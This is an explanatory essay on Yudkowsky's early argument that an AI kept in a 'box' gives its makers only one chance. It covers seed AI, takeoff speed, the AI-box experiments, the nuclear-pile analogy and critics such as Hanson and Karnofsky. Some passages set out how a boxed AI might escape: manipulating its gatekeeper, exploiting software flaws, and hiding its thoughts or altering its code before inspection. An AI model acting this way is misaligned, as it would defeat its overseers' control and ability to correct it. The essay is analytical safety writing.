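# The early Friendly AI argument that a self-improving AI in a box gives its makers only one chance

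## Seed AI, Friendly AI and the proposal to keep an AI in a box

Friendly AI, as the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute used the term, is an AI whose own goals lead it to benefit people and that keeps those goals as it changes itself. Between about 2001 and 2010, they defended this aim against an idea that many people find more natural, which is to build the AI first, study it on an isolated computer (a "box"), and let it out once it looks safe. They argued, roughly, that an AI able to rewrite its own program could go from controllable to uncontainable within weeks or even hours. In their view, isolation might delay its escape but would not prevent it, and nobody would get to repair the damage and try again. They concluded that the AI's goals had to be right beforehand.

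The argument draws on a speculation from the 1960s and terms developed largely on two mailing lists. It is hard to follow or criticise fairly without some knowledge of both.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published this speculation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He drafted it in April 1963 from talks to neuropsychiatrists and electrical engineers, according to a note of his reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.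 The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo remarks that people who quote the passage usually drop this proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The proviso matters here because it shows that Good expected the machine itself to supply the means of control. He gave no speed for the explosion in this passage, and estimates of weeks or hours came later. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which also argues against confinement, repeats that forecast.

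### The Singularity Institute and its mailing lists

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published most of the important texts in this history. Yudkowsky, its research fellow, wrote or co-wrote nearly all of them. By "Singularity" he meant the creation, through technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, and he wanted to bring it about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes the technologies and efforts needed to get there and proposes a self-improving AI as the route.

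In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic specification, as the "deadline" for AI. He thought people would turn it into weapons, and he judged a transhuman AI (the period's term for an AI more capable than any human) to be risky, but less risky than facing those weapons without one. This explains why the choice was so often between a boxed AI and a Friendly one, with little said in favor of building no AI at all.

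Much of the debate about containment took place on two public mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. The Extropians list served a transhumanist movement whose members expected technology to remove the ordinary limits on human life and intelligence. SL4 was Yudkowsky's own list, named for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. The posts are informal and quickly written, and some ideas in the later papers first appear in them.

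### Seed AI, takeoff and Friendliness

A seed AI starts below human level and understands and improves its own design. Yudkowsky (1999), in a post to the Extropians list, said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it has either got all it can out of the available hardware or become intelligent enough to create what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology, after which hardware is no longer a constraint. When another list member recalled seeing the phrase elsewhere about eight months earlier, Yudkowsky replied that he had published it before then, but acknowledged that artificial life researchers might have coined it independently.

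Recursive self-improvement is repeated redesign in which each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. Plenty of software improves without being recursive in this sense. A compiler that compiles its own source code may run faster afterwards, but it is no better at finding new optimisations, so a second pass gains nothing. The takeoff threshold is the level of ability and computing power at which an AI's self-improvement becomes recursive.

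A takeoff follows the threshold, and writers of the period classed takeoffs by speed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a slow takeoff as "months or years to transhumanity" and a hard takeoff as "weeks or hours to superintelligence", though his glossary gives days or hours for the hard case, so the figure was not exact. The two kinds of takeoff also end at different levels of ability. He reserved "superintelligence" for ability enormously beyond the human, whereas a weakly transhuman mind might exceed an ordinary person only by about as much as Einstein did. Later writers often use "slow" for takeoffs that last years or decades, so the old and new uses of the word are easy to confuse.

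The same document gave the fullest early definition of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky used the term for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however advanced they become. He chose the word to cover any behaviour that a person would call friendly, whatever its mechanism, and was not proposing to copy the human instinct for friendship. A solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because neither condition would last as the AI grew. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could constrain the AI by force. By 2010 the emphasis had moved from actions to motives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable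 under self-improvement".

As early as December 1998, Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians list that containment would fail. Yet in the 1999 post that defined seed AI, he said he was certainly not worrying about one becoming a nemesis of humanity. By February 2002 he had added Friendliness to the definition. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote on the Extropians list that seed AI equals general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI, and guessed that the effort would divide into 80, 10 and 10 per cent respectively. His doubts about the box therefore came before his worry about what an unboxed AI would do, so he did not devise them afterwards to make Friendly AI look necessary.

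### The box as its supporters put it

In December 1998, Brian Atkins asked on the Extropians list whether members had already discussed the secure containment of an AI, even a superintelligent one, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply. Many members seemed to believe that such an AI would break out whatever anyone did, which Atkins found "a little far-fetched". Yudkowsky's reply listed software flaws, manipulation of the keepers, physical tricks with the hardware, and the loss of speed from running an AI under heavy security.

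The standard statement of the proposal is a few lines of dialogue on Yudkowsky's AI-box page (2002). One speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware that can affect the outside world only through one communications channel with the original programmers, so that it could not get out "until we were convinced it was safe". Yudkowsky opposed the idea, but his wording agrees with what Atkins had asked about and describes the proposal's appeal fairly.

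The seal removes the AI's physical means of doing harm by denying it a network connection, machinery or anything else it can move. The channel, usually text, is there because without it the AI would be useless and its makers would learn nothing from it. The programmers can use it to ask questions, set problems and assess what they have built before deciding whether to release it. Supporters of the box expected to open it one day, and they wanted to judge the AI's safety by observing it at work, not from theory alone.

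The gatekeeper is the person at the other end of the channel, who talks to the AI and can decide to release it. Supporters of the box had great confidence in this person. In the dialogue on the page, the box's advocate says that no matter what the AI tells him, "I can always just say no", and that he cannot imagine anything even a transhuman mind could say to change that. Yudkowsky responded by offering to play the AI in a chat channel against people who shared this view, and he did so in March and July 2002.

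The proposal has the advantage of requiring no theory of benevolence, which nobody, including Yudkowsky, had in 2001. It also lets the makers gather evidence about the AI before trusting it, as careful engineers do with any untrusted program. Whether that practice also works for a seed AI depends on what kind of system is in the box.

### The main writings, in order

- **2001:** *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, Yudkowsky's theory of how a self-improving mind might work. It supplies the background to the next item.
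- **15 June 2001:** *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design study, and the source of much of the vocabulary above.
- **2002:** the AI-box page, with the dialogue and a suggested protocol for further role-played tests.
- **2004:** *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which Yudkowsky proposed what a Friendly AI should aim at: roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.
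- **2006 and 2008:** "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.
- **Late 2008:** a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, largely about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world in a short time.
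- **2010:** *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's own short summary of its position.

### Why a seed AI is a moving target

An ordinary untrusted program does not change while engineers test it on an isolated machine. If it could not find a hole in the isolation on the first day, it probably still cannot a month later.

A seed AI does not stay fixed in this way, and *Creating Friendly AI* lists the reasons, which it carries over from *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Yudkowsky began with what computers already did better than people. They perform repetitive tasks without boredom, run step-by-step procedures faster than neurons firing 200 times a second, and avoid lapses of attention. He said that none of this has anything to do with intelligence. He then asked what a general intelligence would gain from access to its own source code.

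A seed AI could build itself new senses. Yudkowsky compared the human programmer to a painter born without a visual cortex, who has to paint pixel by pixel and keep track of every dot. A seed AI might have a "codic cortex", a module that does for program code what the visual cortex does for light, and so perceive the structure of a program directly. Through self-observation, it could record one of its own modules at work and replay the run in slow motion. Through what he called conscious learning, it could deliberately debug a skill it had learned, whereas a person can only practise.

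Other items on the list concern computing power and its use. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined enormous numbers of positions without anything like Kasparov's understanding. A mind that combined conscious thought with automatic calculation could wonder how to get its queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while it searched a million moves, and then have the answer. Yudkowsky used "overpower" to mean giving a faculty far more computing power, or more efficient computing, than the human brain gives its equivalent. He also listed freedom from human failings, especially politics. Human geniuses tend to make one or two breakthroughs and then resist new ideas until a younger generation replaces them, whereas a mind that neither ages nor rationalises could make the successive breakthroughs alone.

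Self-improvement ranges from small adjustments to redesigns that need so many simultaneous changes that evolution could never have made them. Yudkowsky considered the loop of self-improvement closed once the AI understands its own code, and the reasoning behind it, well enough to have invented both. Any gain in intelligence, from hardware or software, then makes the AI a better designer, which lets it design a more intelligent mind.

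After the people guarding the box examine a self-improving AI and judge whether it is safe, it may change before they act on that judgement. Reading the source code helps less than it would with a normal program, because the AI may come to know that code better than they do. On the AI-box page, Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and change how its thoughts appeared before an inspector saw either.

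Sealed hardware fixes the number of processors, which limits overpower, and keeps nanotechnology out of the AI's reach for as long as the seal holds. Of the two limits in the 1999 definition, the boxed AI is therefore left with the hardware one. But the other advantages on the list need only access to the source code. How far they could take an AI on a fixed set of machines is an empirical question, and the Institute's writers suspected that the answer was a long way. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited a predominant view among AI researchers that software was the bottleneck, and inferred that there might be a glut of hardware by the time someone wrote the right program. The makers could stop the AI from improving itself by denying it access to its own code, but it would then no longer be a seed AI and would not do the job they had built it for.

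All this was projection, and Yudkowsky said that the toolbox of seed AI was unknown because nobody had built one. His closest example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat made almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as pieces of code. Some heuristics spliced and altered others, including the ones that did the altering. One changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Many of the altered heuristics crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Yudkowsky counted it as the first attempt at a seed AI but conceded that it had no general intelligence and came nowhere near understanding its own design. Eurisko is weak evidence that an AI could have a codic cortex or do the work of several generations of scientists. But the gatekeeper's problem arises much earlier, as soon as a program can change its abilities between inspection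 and release, and Eurisko was already rewriting its own rules, though clumsily.

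## The argument that a box gets only one trial

Because a seed AI changes, its box has to hold whatever the AI becomes, and not only what its makers first put inside. Yudkowsky's case against relying on a box starts from this fact and adds claims about how fast the AI improves and what an escape would cost. The claims lie scattered across several chapters of *Creating Friendly AI*. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises:

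1. Past some threshold, the AI improves faster than its overseers can respond.
2. It then exceeds what the box and its keepers can withstand.
3. Nobody can reverse an escape.
4. Tests on weaker versions of the AI do not show how the box will fare against a stronger one.

The conclusion is that a restraint can at most delay an escape and may get only one real test. This can be summarized as a "one-shot bet", though Yudkowsky's closest wording in 2001 was "Get it right the first time".

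The claim about delay follows from premise 2, since the box holds only until the AI exceeds it. The first serious attempt may also be the last because, under the other premises, the overseers have no time to strengthen the box, no way to recover once it fails, and no earlier failure to warn them. All of this assumes that the makers keep running the AI past the threshold. If they shut it down well before that point, the box is never tested at that level, but they also don't get the AI they set out to build.

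### How far the 2001 text supports each premise

Yudkowsky was explicit that AIs might improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards. He told designers not to count on human input while an AI was changing its own architecture. He also argued that takeoff might catch the makers unprepared, because nothing links the takeoff threshold to how much work the programmers have done on the AI's goals. And if AI is developed late, when there is a glut of hardware, takeoff could begin at a lower level of intelligence and go faster. This reasoning does not settle whether self-improvement really would outrun its overseers, which is a question of evidence.

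Yudkowsky even applied the worry to Eurisko. He wrote that Lenat took a real though tiny risk when he first switched the program on, because no such system had ever existed and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. If a hard takeoff had occurred, nothing in the design could have guided what followed.

Yudkowsky also stated premise 2 in the text, but he asked readers to grant it and did not argue for it. He wrote that an unFriendly transhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no Internet access and only a text terminal. He considered the loss definite if the AI were loose on the Internet, so his "probably" allows some chance that the box would work. In a half-joking list of film clichés about AI, he counted the idea that a newborn AI could take over the world's computer network in five minutes as fairly realistic,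 because people are bad at network security.

An AI could improve too fast for anyone to follow and still stop short of the level it needs to escape its box. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong ("FOOM" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff), considers a supercomputer whose takeoff hits a hard limit at 10^25 operations per second. The writer thought such an AI might seize every device that can receive transmissions, including cars, satellites and factories, but admitted to not understanding encryption well and allowed that a plausible investment in computer security might keep the AI out. Both outcomes are guesses, but the example shows that premise 2 needs its own support even if premise 1 is true.

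The argument also assumes that the AI would use its ability to get out. Yudkowsky feared that an AI's goals would go wrong and lead it to do things that people would consider hostile. He did not think it would resent captivity, and he called the idea of a rebellious AI silly because resentment of exploitation evolved in social animals.

In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over whether even this much follows from great ability. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a program that takes in data and a possible action and only prints a prediction of the result. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code, and he thought the same might happen with prediction, in which case a fast takeoff would not have to be unsafe. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who shared the Singularity Institute's worries,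 replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone need only connect it to a trivial second program that repeatedly queries it for the best way to reach some goal and carries out the answers. Karnofsky compared his program to Google Maps, which gives directions but does not drive the car unless someone takes the trouble to connect it, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that. Tallinn's reply is stronger if many people have access to the system, and Karnofsky's is stronger if only a few careful people do. Either way, the one-trial argument depends on an unstated premise that the AI or someone using it pursues a goal that confinement obstructs.

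In 2001, Yudkowsky only implied that an escape would be irreversible. He defined a nonrecoverable error as one that makes the AI stop wanting to be Friendly and that wipes out, disables or bypasses the mechanisms for correcting errors. This definition concerns a failure of the AI's goals, and a Friendly AI that escaped would do no harm that needed reversing. For an unFriendly AI, irreversibility follows from his expectation that it would become the first self-modifying transhuman AI, with at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. Tallinn stated the point directly ten years later, when he told Karnofsky that every kind of hard takeoff is dangerous because people could not steer it once it began or undo it afterwards.

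Yudkowsky had a personal reason to take this seriously. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described an AI he had once meant to build and had come to believe would have been fatal. He had no code and was not about to run anything, but he refused to take comfort from that, because he had intended, as he put it, to build the gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger. He found the mistake by thinking about the design, and if he was right about the design, nobody could have learned of the mistake by running the AI.

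Premise 4 needs the most reconstruction. Yudkowsky warned that designers who watch an AI handle the problems they expected have not learned that it can handle problems they did not expect. He also wrote that a careful designer should assume that an AI which tried to hide unFriendly thoughts would probably succeed. Both remarks are about testing the AI's goals, but a short inference extends them to the box. When a weak AI stays inside, its makers learn only that a weak AI cannot get out. The more general error is to trust a system outside the contexts in which people have tested it. Yudkowsky (2012) called this "technical failure" in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. His example was an old story, which he admitted may be apocryphal, about a neural network that failed at classifying photographs of tanks. He added that such failures are a real concern for anyone who builds and tests neural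 networks.

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that early tests are worthless. If a weak AI escapes from a box, the box is certainly bad, so a test can reveal a bad box even if no test can prove that a box is safe. Yudkowsky himself wanted to rely on early tests of another kind, which he called wisdom tournaments. In these, an AI would work out how it would behave with faulty hardware, false information, misleading moral advice and even an instinct to kill. He thought that if the AI stayed Friendly through all that, its makers would have built it superbly. He must therefore have believed that evidence about an AI's goals carries over to its more intelligent successors better than evidence about its box does. His further step from restraints to goals depends on this belief.

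### A cautious assumption and a forecast

Yudkowsky argued that a careful forecaster and a careful designer of Friendly AI should often assume opposite things. He gave the example of an engineer planning a toll bridge, who would cautiously assume half the expected number of drivers when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, when deciding how strong the bridge must be. He set out the differences in a table, paraphrased below.

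| Question | Cautious answer in forecasting | Cautious answer in designing Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help or operations in the real world | Rapidly and under its own direction, possibly with no human input |
| What does it need in order to take off? | Nearly human intelligence | The ability to modify itself, even without general intelligence |
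| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years to transhuman ability | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| What changes must Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in the AI's intelligence, outlook and design | Drastic changes in all of these |
| What power does the AI have? | It has to cooperate with people to succeed and survive | It has nanotechnology of its own and need not bargain |
| What if something goes wrong? | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must become transhuman without one nonrecoverable error |

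The right-hand column specifies what designers should prepare for. Yudkowsky noted that a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, but a tank may not be able to cross one built for minivans. Similarly, he expected an AI that stayed Friendly when it had nanotechnology to stay Friendly when running traffic lights. He argued that the stakes justified preparing for the more extreme case. A traffic-control AI is responsible for a few million lives and a transhuman AI affects billions, so if lives are strictly counted, a 0.1 per cent chance of a transhuman AI matters as much as a traffic-control AI that is certain to exist. He did not accept such strict counting, but thought that designers should consider stakes as well as probability when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

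Read as a specification, the last row means that the makers should not rely entirely on being able to shut the AI down. It does not imply that a shutdown would fail, and it gives no reason to leave out an off switch, which can still serve as an extra precaution.

In the next section of the same document, however, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario", as well as because it was the conservative assumption and the one with the highest stakes. High stakes are no evidence for this forecast. It needs evidence about how self-improvement works, and it should be open to refutation by events. In an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, a believer in fast takeoff described an outcome that would count against it. The writer would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed an unrestricted Turing test, covering every human ability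 that an hour's conversation can examine, and life as we know it was still going on two years later. This makes the forecast refutable, though the test is very demanding because the writer also held that an AI has to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

Karnofsky's notes of his call with Tallinn defined a hard takeoff as one that gives people no time to react, and Tallinn agreed by email that "by definition we simply won't have time to react!" Premise 1 is then true of every hard takeoff, and the only uncertainty is whether one will happen. This definition can hide the difference between assuming a hard takeoff and predicting one. Tallinn put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits, which is more than enough to justify a specification that assumes one but well short of a confident forecast.

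The forecast matters more when the cautious design is slow, expensive or unlikely to work, because the makers then need to know how probable the danger is before choosing that design over something more modest. Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and acknowledged that engineers can always pick assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, argues that developers who ignore Friendliness would probably finish before anyone who insisted on proving it. It adds that working on a provably friendly AI with little hope of success might still be right if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first general AIs, but that nobody knew whether it would.

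Preparing for a single trial also requires some idea of what the danger looks like. Tallinn compared the work on Friendly AI to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who took part in Karnofsky and Tallinn's call and later became head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted the case for being conservative about dangerous possibilities but doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what people imagined that the steps they associated with defusing it were the most likely to set it off. The philosopher Colin Allen raised a related objection in his reply to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*: Yudkowsky asks readers to flash forward to a time when AI is superhuman but gives no clue how it gets there. The risks might be quite different if the route to superhuman AI ran through self-driving cars than if it ran through military robots. These objections weaken the inference from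 "assume the worst" to one particular worst case, but they don't affect the advice to avoid relying on the box alone, which has little downside on any of these routes.

### Three meanings of "one chance"

"One chance" can mean that the makers cannot try again after a failure, that they cannot run an informative test beforehand, or that they cannot correct the AI once takeoff has started. People often treat these as one claim, as Tallinn did when he said that a hard takeoff allows neither correction nor reversal. Each can be true while the other two are false, as three hypothetical cases show.

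Suppose that an AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, and that its keepers would get no second chance if it escaped, because nobody could recapture it. They could still test the box every month against an AI barely stronger than last month's, and pause or alter the AI whenever the results worried them.

An AI's makers may be able to survive a failure even if their earlier tests were uninformative. Suppose an AI becomes so much more persuasive from one version to the next that conversations with the old version are useless for predicting what the new one will do. The new version runs only on a single, specially built machine in a building that its makers control. If it talks its gatekeeper into connecting a network cable, the makers notice, cut the power and start again under stricter rules.

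An AI's makers could have more than one trial even if they cannot correct it during takeoff. Suppose that an AI completes its takeoff in a minute, too fast for anyone to step in, but its hardware always stops it short of being able to break out. Its makers can run it on small machines first and find that the level it reaches rises predictably with the size of the machine. If they dislike a result, they can restore a backup, change the design, and try again.

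Yudkowsky took a comparison from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Some people worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have stopped such a fire or repeated the experiment after it. But physicists could calculate whether this would happen, and he cited a 1946 paper by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller showing that the reaction could not sustain itself. He found it disturbing that people had considered a risk of perhaps three in a million serious enough to write a paper about, while nobody, as far as he knew, had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk. The makers of a seed AI could not replace the dangerous trial with a calculation, because they had no theory from which to calculate how far a self-improving program would go or whether a given box would hold it.

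Yudkowsky held only one of the three claims, the one about retries, without much qualification, and he applied it only to errors that destroy the means of correcting errors. He thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and he wanted an AI that could recover from them. He did not think correction during takeoff was strictly impossible, since he proposed a controlled ascent, in which the AI would pause until its programmers caught up. Tallinn hoped for "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that the AI would not notice, to shut it down if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. Later versions of the argument do not assume a hard takeoff. In a discussion of *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay against building superintelligence, one participant asked whether having three years to work on near-human AIs would change the conclusion.

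### The arithmetic of repeated use

A box that almost always works can still be likely to fail eventually. As an illustration, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, suppose that a box holds with probability 0.99 each time its keepers use it and that the uses are independent. The probability that it holds through *n* uses is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(no escape in *n* uses) = 0.99^*n*

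The chance of no escape in 100 uses is about 0.37, so an escape is more likely than not. The chance of no escape falls just below one half at the 69th use and is under 1 per cent after 500 uses. To have a 0.99 chance of no escape in 100 uses, the keepers would need a box that fails only about once in 10,000 uses.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can overstate or understate the risk. If the whole 1 per cent risk is that the box has a fixed flaw which any AI would find during the first use, then a box that survives the first use will survive all of them, and the probability of getting through 100 uses is still 0.99. With a seed AI, assuming independence probably understates the risk, because the AI grows more capable between uses. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent at the first use and rises by one percentage point at each later use, the box has only about a 0.57 chance of lasting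 ten uses, compared with 0.90 at a constant 1 per cent, and its chance of lasting twelve is below one half.

Now suppose that the keepers survive every failure and follow it with a repair that halves the chance of the next one. Starting again from 1 per cent, seven repairs bring the risk below 1 in 10,000 per use, the reliability the keepers needed. Most engineering becomes reliable in this way. Allen wrote in his reply to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that engineers modify designs they have inherited, and that their work "always [...] involves cycles of testing and refinement". If the first failure is final, the keepers have to reach the same reliability without learning from any failure.

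The builders might try to make the first failure survivable by putting a second barrier behind the first. Yudkowsky suggested something like this for the wisdom tournaments, where the AI would have to imagine a hostile version of itself without letting that version out. He wrote that running the hostile version in a software sandbox would put only one small barrier in its way. He advised the builders to decide how bad they expect things to get, build one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad and another for problems ten times as bad, and then act as though only the first layer existed. If that layer ever failed, they should abandon the operation or at least strengthen the second. Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 uses will fail together once in 10,000, and a breach of the first alone warns the builders while they can still act. But the layers are independent only if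 whatever defeats one leaves the other intact. An AI that gained a great deal of ability between one use and the next could get through both on the same day.

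## How fast self-improvement was expected to be

The faster an AI improves itself, the more capable it could become between one use of a box and the next. The Institute's writers expected self-improvement to be very fast, and the one-trial argument depends mostly on that expectation.

### The reasons for weeks or hours

Near the start of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting an AI to improve quickly: recursive self-improvement, the ability to add computing hardware, and "the faster clock speed of transistors relative to neurons". He and his colleagues also cited an AI's access to its own source code and the computing power that might be idle when the takeoff began.

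A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a desktop processor in 2001 ran about a billion cycles a second, several million times as many. In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky used a round factor of one million. An AI that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky wrote that it would do 19,500 years' thinking in a week, though a million weeks is closer to 19,200 years.

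The ratio overstates how much faster an AI would get things done. A processor cycle does much less than a thought, and billions of neurons operate at once, so a program may need a great many cycles to do what a brain does in one step. A fast AI also has to wait for anything that happens outside its processors. In the chapter's story of how an AI might acquire nanotechnology, it designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by e-mail, and has its first machines in about a week. Deliveries take up far more of that week than thinking does, and Yudkowsky wondered whether the AI could save time by paying for a rush courier.

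Unlike people, who cannot add neurons to their brains, a program can run on more machines as soon as someone, or the program itself, obtains them. If there were a glut of hardware, the program's computing power would increase abruptly, but only once. After the AI has filled the available machines, it needs new ones, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

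Access to its own source code lets an AI improve itself faster, because no change has to wait for a team of programmers to agree on it, write it and test it.

These reasons make a very fast takeoff conceivable, but Yudkowsky called it likely without much further argument. He described an AI that reaches superintelligence and nanotechnology in "the minimum-time material trajectory", meaning the quickest route that physics allows. Real projects are slower because they have bugs, failed experiments and dead ends. By 2008 he was more guarded. He still thought sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not, but declined to give narrow confidence intervals and said a strategy should not leave people worse off if no jump came.

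### The nuclear pile

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also explained how steady work could produce a sudden jump, by analogy with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started that reaction in Chicago in December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further fissions each fission causes.

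Now let *k* be the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. One improvement leads to *k* more, these lead to *k*² more, and so on:

total = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, the terms shrink and the total is finite. Multiplying the series by *k* gives the same series without its first term, which is 1, so the total minus *k* times the total equals 1, and the total is 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the total grows without limit.

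Yudkowsky compared a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average with one that triggers 1.0006, the value that Fermi's pile reached. The first leads to a total of 1/0.0006, or about 1,667 improvements, while the second starts a process that never stops by itself. The two values differ by only about 0.12 per cent, and the running totals take a long time to diverge.

| Rounds completed | Total at *k* = 0.9994 | Total at *k* = 1.0006 |
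|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |
| No limit | 1,667 | unbounded |

Fermi's team added material to the pile slowly and steadily, and its behaviour changed when *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky inferred that programmers might improve an AI at an even pace for years and then see a huge leap without having changed how they worked. He also warned against confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of an AI once it exists. Physicists needed years to build the pile, but the reactions inside it ran much faster than human thought.

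The analogy is a reply to people who expect steady research to produce steady progress. It gives no reason to think that *k* for a seed AI would ever rise above 1, or stay above 1 if it did. It also leaves out how large each improvement is. One fission releases about as much energy as another, but programmers often find the big gains first. If each improvement in an endless chain were worth half as much as the one before, the whole chain would be worth only twice the first improvement.

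### The time each round takes

An accurate value of *k* would not be enough to predict how long a takeoff lasts, because that also depends on the time between an improvement and the further improvements it leads to. The chapter's figures for the pile show how much this delay matters.

Fermi's pile doubled its activity about every two minutes, slowly enough for people to watch it climb and shut it down. At *k* = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,156 rounds, or roughly two minutes if the average neutron lives about a tenth of a second, as the chapter says. The average is that long because a few neutrons are released late. According to the chapter, 100 fissions release 242 prompt neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second and another 1.58 neutrons after ten seconds on average. Those figures give an average of 0.065 seconds and a doubling time of about 75 seconds, so the chapter's tenth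 of a second is somewhat high but the right order of magnitude. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled its activity roughly every tenth of a second.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI. The table shows how long the number of improvements per round would take to double, for different values of *k* and round lengths.

| Time per round | *k* = 1.0006 | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 2 |
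|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 day | 3.2 years | 7 days | 1 day |
| 3 months | 289 years | 22 months | 3 months |

The late neutrons also suggest an argument for slower takeoffs. Without them, *k* in Fermi's pile would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died out. Because the pile needed the late neutrons to pass 1, the reaction grew at their slower pace. A seed AI might be in the same position. If quick edits to its own code gave a *k* just below 1, and only slower work such as new experiments or new hardware raised it above 1, the slower work would set the speed of the takeoff.

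Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the modern version of this analysis, in which the whole research system improves itself and people may be part of it. His counterpart of *k* is a reproduction number:

R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much an increase in the AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify from one round to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. In Burtsev's simplest model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without moving R across the threshold of 1, so progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. However much work the system does, the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln R/τ, where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement returns in a new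 system. Burtsev also finds that the growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the threshold. A process that has just become self-amplifying may therefore look like ordinary acceleration for some time, which makes a sudden leap at the threshold less likely than the pile analogy suggests.

The delay may be the largest difference between the seed AI of 2001 and the systems that companies now build. A program that edits its own code might finish a round in seconds. Today's systems get most of their abilities from training, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. They mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but say that nobody knows how far these can go. With three-month rounds, even an R of 2 allows at most one doubling every three months, so a takeoff in weeks would need much shorter rounds.

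### Hanson's doubts about one project pulling ahead

In November 2008, Robin Hanson asked the readers of *Overcoming Bias* to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. The imaginary firm, UberTool, has found tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to improve them in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts from the debate that followed.

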